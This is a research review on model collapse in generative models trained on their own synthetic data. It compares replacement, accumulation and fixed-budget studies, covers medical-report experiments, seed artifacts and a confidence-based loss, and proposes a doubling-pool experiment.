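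Gonzalo Martínez and colleagues reported in 2023 that image quality fell quickly even when data accumulated. According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the decline seems to happen only when each generation adds twice as many synthetic images as the pool already holds. The pool then triples each time, and after three generations less than 4% of it is real. Two thirds of each new pool comes from the latest model, which is close to replacing the data entirely. This fast growth may account for part of the disagreement between the two studies, but Martínez's team also used a different architecture and a much smaller dataset, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave the discrepancy unexplained.

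### Keeping everything, or training on a fixed budget

*Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024; published at ICML 2025) compared three workflows: replacement, accumulation, and accumulation with a fixed training budget, in which each model trains on a random subset of the pool. The experiments fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,500 instructions and replies. Over ten successive models, with equal batches of synthetic data and no new real data, the loss on real text rose under replacement and stayed about level under accumulation.

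Kazdan and colleagues tested the fixed budget in five settings, from Gaussians to language models, and the results fell between those for replacement and full accumulation. The loss rose faster than with full accumulation but usually levelled off, though at a higher value.

*Break Step* examined the released Gemma data files and found that the sampling script sent 64 identical empty prompts at a time with the same random seed, and that the seeds restarted in every run. In one iteration of the 27-billion-parameter model's data, three quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times each. Some of the damage that Kazdan and colleagues measured may therefore come from the sampling script, but the audit does not estimate how much.

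They also fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter model once on each of many mixtures of real and synthetic examples. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about a thousand synthetic ones lowered the loss. With more real data, adding synthetic examples almost always raised it, and a purely real dataset could give a lower loss than a mixed one containing ten times as many real examples.

The simplest model is kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every data point and adds the curves up. A sample from it is a data point plus some noise, so if the curves have a fixed width h, the output always has h² more variance than the training data. With h equal to 1 and equal batches, the variance of the training data has grown by about 4.2 by the hundredth model if the data accumulate, compared with 99 if each new batch replaces the previous one.

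Kazdan and colleagues prove that the loss on real data grows without limit in this case, even when data accumulate, but "very slowly". For two-dimensional data it eventually grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of generations, so it would rise by only about 1.1 between generation 100 and generation one million. In their plots, which cover 100 generations, the loss looks stable. On some datasets it even fell at first, because the curves started out too narrow and the added blur filled the gaps between points. The increase stays bounded if the width of the curves shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/5) as the pool grows, which is how statisticians normally set it.

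The table shows how far each of these runs advanced the logarithmic clock, assuming equal batches throughout.

| Run with accumulation | Growth of the pool | Clock | Loss on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues, stories | 4-fold | 1.1 | fell slightly |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues, molecules | 8-fold | 1.7 | about level |
| Kazdan and colleagues, Gemma 2 | 10-fold | 1.9 | about level |
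| Kazdan and colleagues, kernel density estimation | 100-fold | 4.2 | about level, but proven to grow without limit |

The hospital that turns 1,000 records into a million would reach 6.9.

### Medical records

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested three remedies on medical data. In the text experiments they fine-tuned GPT-2 on 5,000 radiology reports, had it write the next 5,000, and repeated this for four generations, starting each time from the original pretrained weights. Training on synthetic reports alone raised perplexity on real reports 39-fold, to 212.

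The first remedy He and colleagues tested was more synthetic data. When the training set grew to 25,000 reports by the fourth generation, perplexity reached 347, and they conclude that extra volume speeds up the damage. But the lower perplexity in their comparison is 211.5 ± 209.0, so the results support only the weaker conclusion that volume did not help. For chest X-ray images, a fivefold larger synthetic set improved FID by only about 10%, and the share of male patients still rose from 53% to 74%. These training sets contained no real data, so the experiment does not test a pool that keeps its real records. It resembles replacement with growing batches, where the size-matched control on children's stories had also failed.

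The second remedy was to give real reports a fixed share of each training set, which amounts to anchoring. Perplexity ended at 8.2 with 25% real data, 6.8 with 50% and 6.2 with 75%, compared with about 5.4 for the first model. The third remedy combined 25% real data with a filter. The team used a separate language model to compare synthetic reports with real ones, kept the closest three quarters of the synthetic reports, and favoured the most unusual real ones. Perplexity barely changed, at 8.1, but the models used 93 different words instead of 43. On X-ray images, filtering improved FID by 40%, bringing it near the result for 50% real data without a filter.

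The first model used thousands of different words. A model trained on data that was 25% real reports could still predict real reports fairly well, but its own reports used 43 different words, and filtering only raised this to 93.

### Reused random draws and a real-data control

*Break Step* found that some fast collapses come from repeated random seeds. One of its models, StableLM-2-1.6B, trained for three generations, each on 2,100 of its own texts. With the same seed for all requests in every generation, the fraction of unique four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15. When the requests still shared a seed but it changed each generation, the fraction ended at 0.95, so the fast loss required the same random draws both across requests and across generations.

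The models still degraded when the seeds were independent. In five of the eight models, perplexity after three generations was about 1.3 to 2 times its starting value. The other three became incoherent. IBM's Granite-3.3-2B wrote strings of brackets and punctuation, but its diversity score stayed near 1 because no two strings were alike. All these runs discarded earlier data, so they give evidence about the size of the error in one round, but not about a closed pool.

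Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, continued training Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five generations, each generation only on the previous one's output. As a control, which most earlier work lacks, they trained a second copy of each model for as many steps on fresh real text. By the fifth generation, perplexity on unseen real text was 2.13 times the control's for the self-trained Pythia and 1.46 times the control's for the self-trained Gemma.

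The self-trained Pythia model looks about 2.8 times worse than at its starting point, but part of that has nothing to do with synthetic data. Perplexity also rose in the control, which trained on real text, from 23 to about 30, because training continued. Gupte and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations drifted, in Gemma mostly in the later layers. They ran each sequence of models only once, so the gaps include an unknown amount of chance. Like the seed experiments, theirs kept no real data.

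### A loss function that ignores confident tokens

Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, changed the training objective instead of the data. Their loss function, which also appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, skips every token that the model gives a probability above a threshold such as 0.9. Models assign unusually high probabilities to text they generated, so the skipped tokens are mostly synthetic.

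The test used LLaMA and Gemma models with about a billion parameters and ran for six stages. Each stage added one new portion of human text, and the newest model rewrote all the earlier portions. The setup therefore combined fresh real data with replacement of the old real data. By the last stage, about a sixth of the training data was real.

The abstract's figure of 2.3 times more synthetic data comes from a narrower test. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues counted how many times the first portion was rewritten before a model answered fewer than 75% of questions about it correctly, where guessing gives 50%. With the ordinary loss, accuracy fell below 75% between the first and second rewriting, and with the new loss it did so after three. The preprint's conclusion gives the improvement as 1.7 times.

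On a mixed dataset of Wikipedia text, everyday reasoning and school mathematics, LLaMA's final average benchmark score was 2.6 points higher with the new loss. It was already 1.8 points higher before any synthetic data was added, so much of the lead is a general training gain. The method also adds an error that opposes the model's bias, and the two cancel only if the method's threshold matches that bias. In a simulation with a Gaussian whose variance shrank each round, a threshold of 0.85 slowed the collapse, but one of 0.80 could make the variance grow without limit.

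### Why a flat loss is weak evidence

Most of the evidence that degradation stays bounded is a flat curve of average loss on real data. For a large enough model, that curve would stay nearly flat even if the synthetic data were useless.

Suppose a fraction w of the documents in the pool is real, and a model learns the pool's distribution perfectly. It then gives every real document at least w times the probability that a perfect model of the real distribution would give it. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, the loss on the whole document rises by at most ln(1/w). After three synthetic batches, each as large as the real data, w is one quarter and the loss rises by at most 1.39, or 0.007 per token in a 200-token story. If synthetic data made the pool a million times larger, the rise would still be at most 0.07 per token.

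This holds even if every synthetic document is gibberish. A few words are enough to identify the kind of document, and from then on the model predicts a real story as well as before. Without a prompt, though, it would produce gibberish three times out of four. Real networks have limited capacity and lose more than this, but the calculation explains several results. Gerstgrasser and colleagues sampled one series of stories at a temperature of 0.3, a strong distortion that in theory must eventually destroy variety. When each new dataset replaced the last, the loss reached 9.85 by the tenth model. When the data accumulated, the fourth model's loss was 1.75, almost the same as at temperature 1. The same pattern appears in the autoencoders that could reconstruct glasses but rarely generated them, and in the medical models that had low perplexity but a 43-word vocabulary.

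Average loss also changes little when a model gets worse at rare cases, even important ones. If a model halves the probability of something that occurs once in 1,000 tokens, its average loss rises by about 0.0007. In the medical study, a model trained under replacement on 216,307 radiology reports had stopped mentioning masses, nodules and fractures by the fourth generation, all findings that a radiologist must not miss.

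The other gap is scale, because the language models here have at most a few billion parameters, apart from Gemma 2, which Kazdan and colleagues only fine-tuned. In the larger-scale *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. Models trained on rephrased web pages did about as well as those trained on the original pages. Training only on textbook-style text that a model had written from scratch gave a notably higher loss. Adding this text to web text helped when it made up a third of the data and hurt when it made up two thirds.

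Kang and colleagues ran only one round of the loop, so they didn't test whether the error repeats in later rounds. Rephrased pages also carry information from the human documents they are based on, which a closed loop would not have.

### What a decisive run would measure

To distinguish bounded from unbounded drift, an experiment would need to keep its real data, add uncurated synthetic data, and double the pool in every generation. If all batches are the same size, the drift flattens in both cases. With doubling, each new batch makes up half the pool, so an error of constant size shifts the pool by the same amount in every generation and the drift grows linearly. If the error instead shrinks as one over the square root of the pool's size, each shift is about 0.7 times the previous one, and the drift slows noticeably within a few generations.

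Ten doublings are feasible if the run starts small. From 10 million real tokens, the pool would reach about 10 billion, and the eleven models together would train on about 20 billion, a tenth of what Kang and colleagues used for each of their largest runs. A model trained on 10 million tokens produces poor text, so the experiment would have to be repeated from larger starting points and with larger models. Repeating it would also test whether the error shrinks with scale, which the whole question depends on.

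The main measurement should be of the text the models write without a prompt. Researchers could choose a few hundred features of known frequency, including words that occur once in 100,000 sentences, and count them in each generation's output. A large fixed model could produce the real data, much as one did for TinyStories. Researchers would then have unlimited test data and could calculate the true probability of any sentence.

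Experiments would need a control model that trains on the real data alone for as many steps as the model trained on the pool, which the experiments on stories lacked. Every request would need its own random seed. Researchers would also need to repeat the whole loop several times from the same real data to distinguish random errors, which would push the runs in different directions, from a systematic error, which would push them all the same way.

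Even with this design, ten doublings might not be enough to distinguish a constant error from one that shrinks as the tenth root of the pool's size, because each shift would be only 7% smaller than the last. The size of the shift would still be useful to know. A feature that loses 1% of its frequency with each doubling loses about 10% by the time the pool has grown a thousandfold, and one that loses 10% with each doubling loses nearly two thirds.
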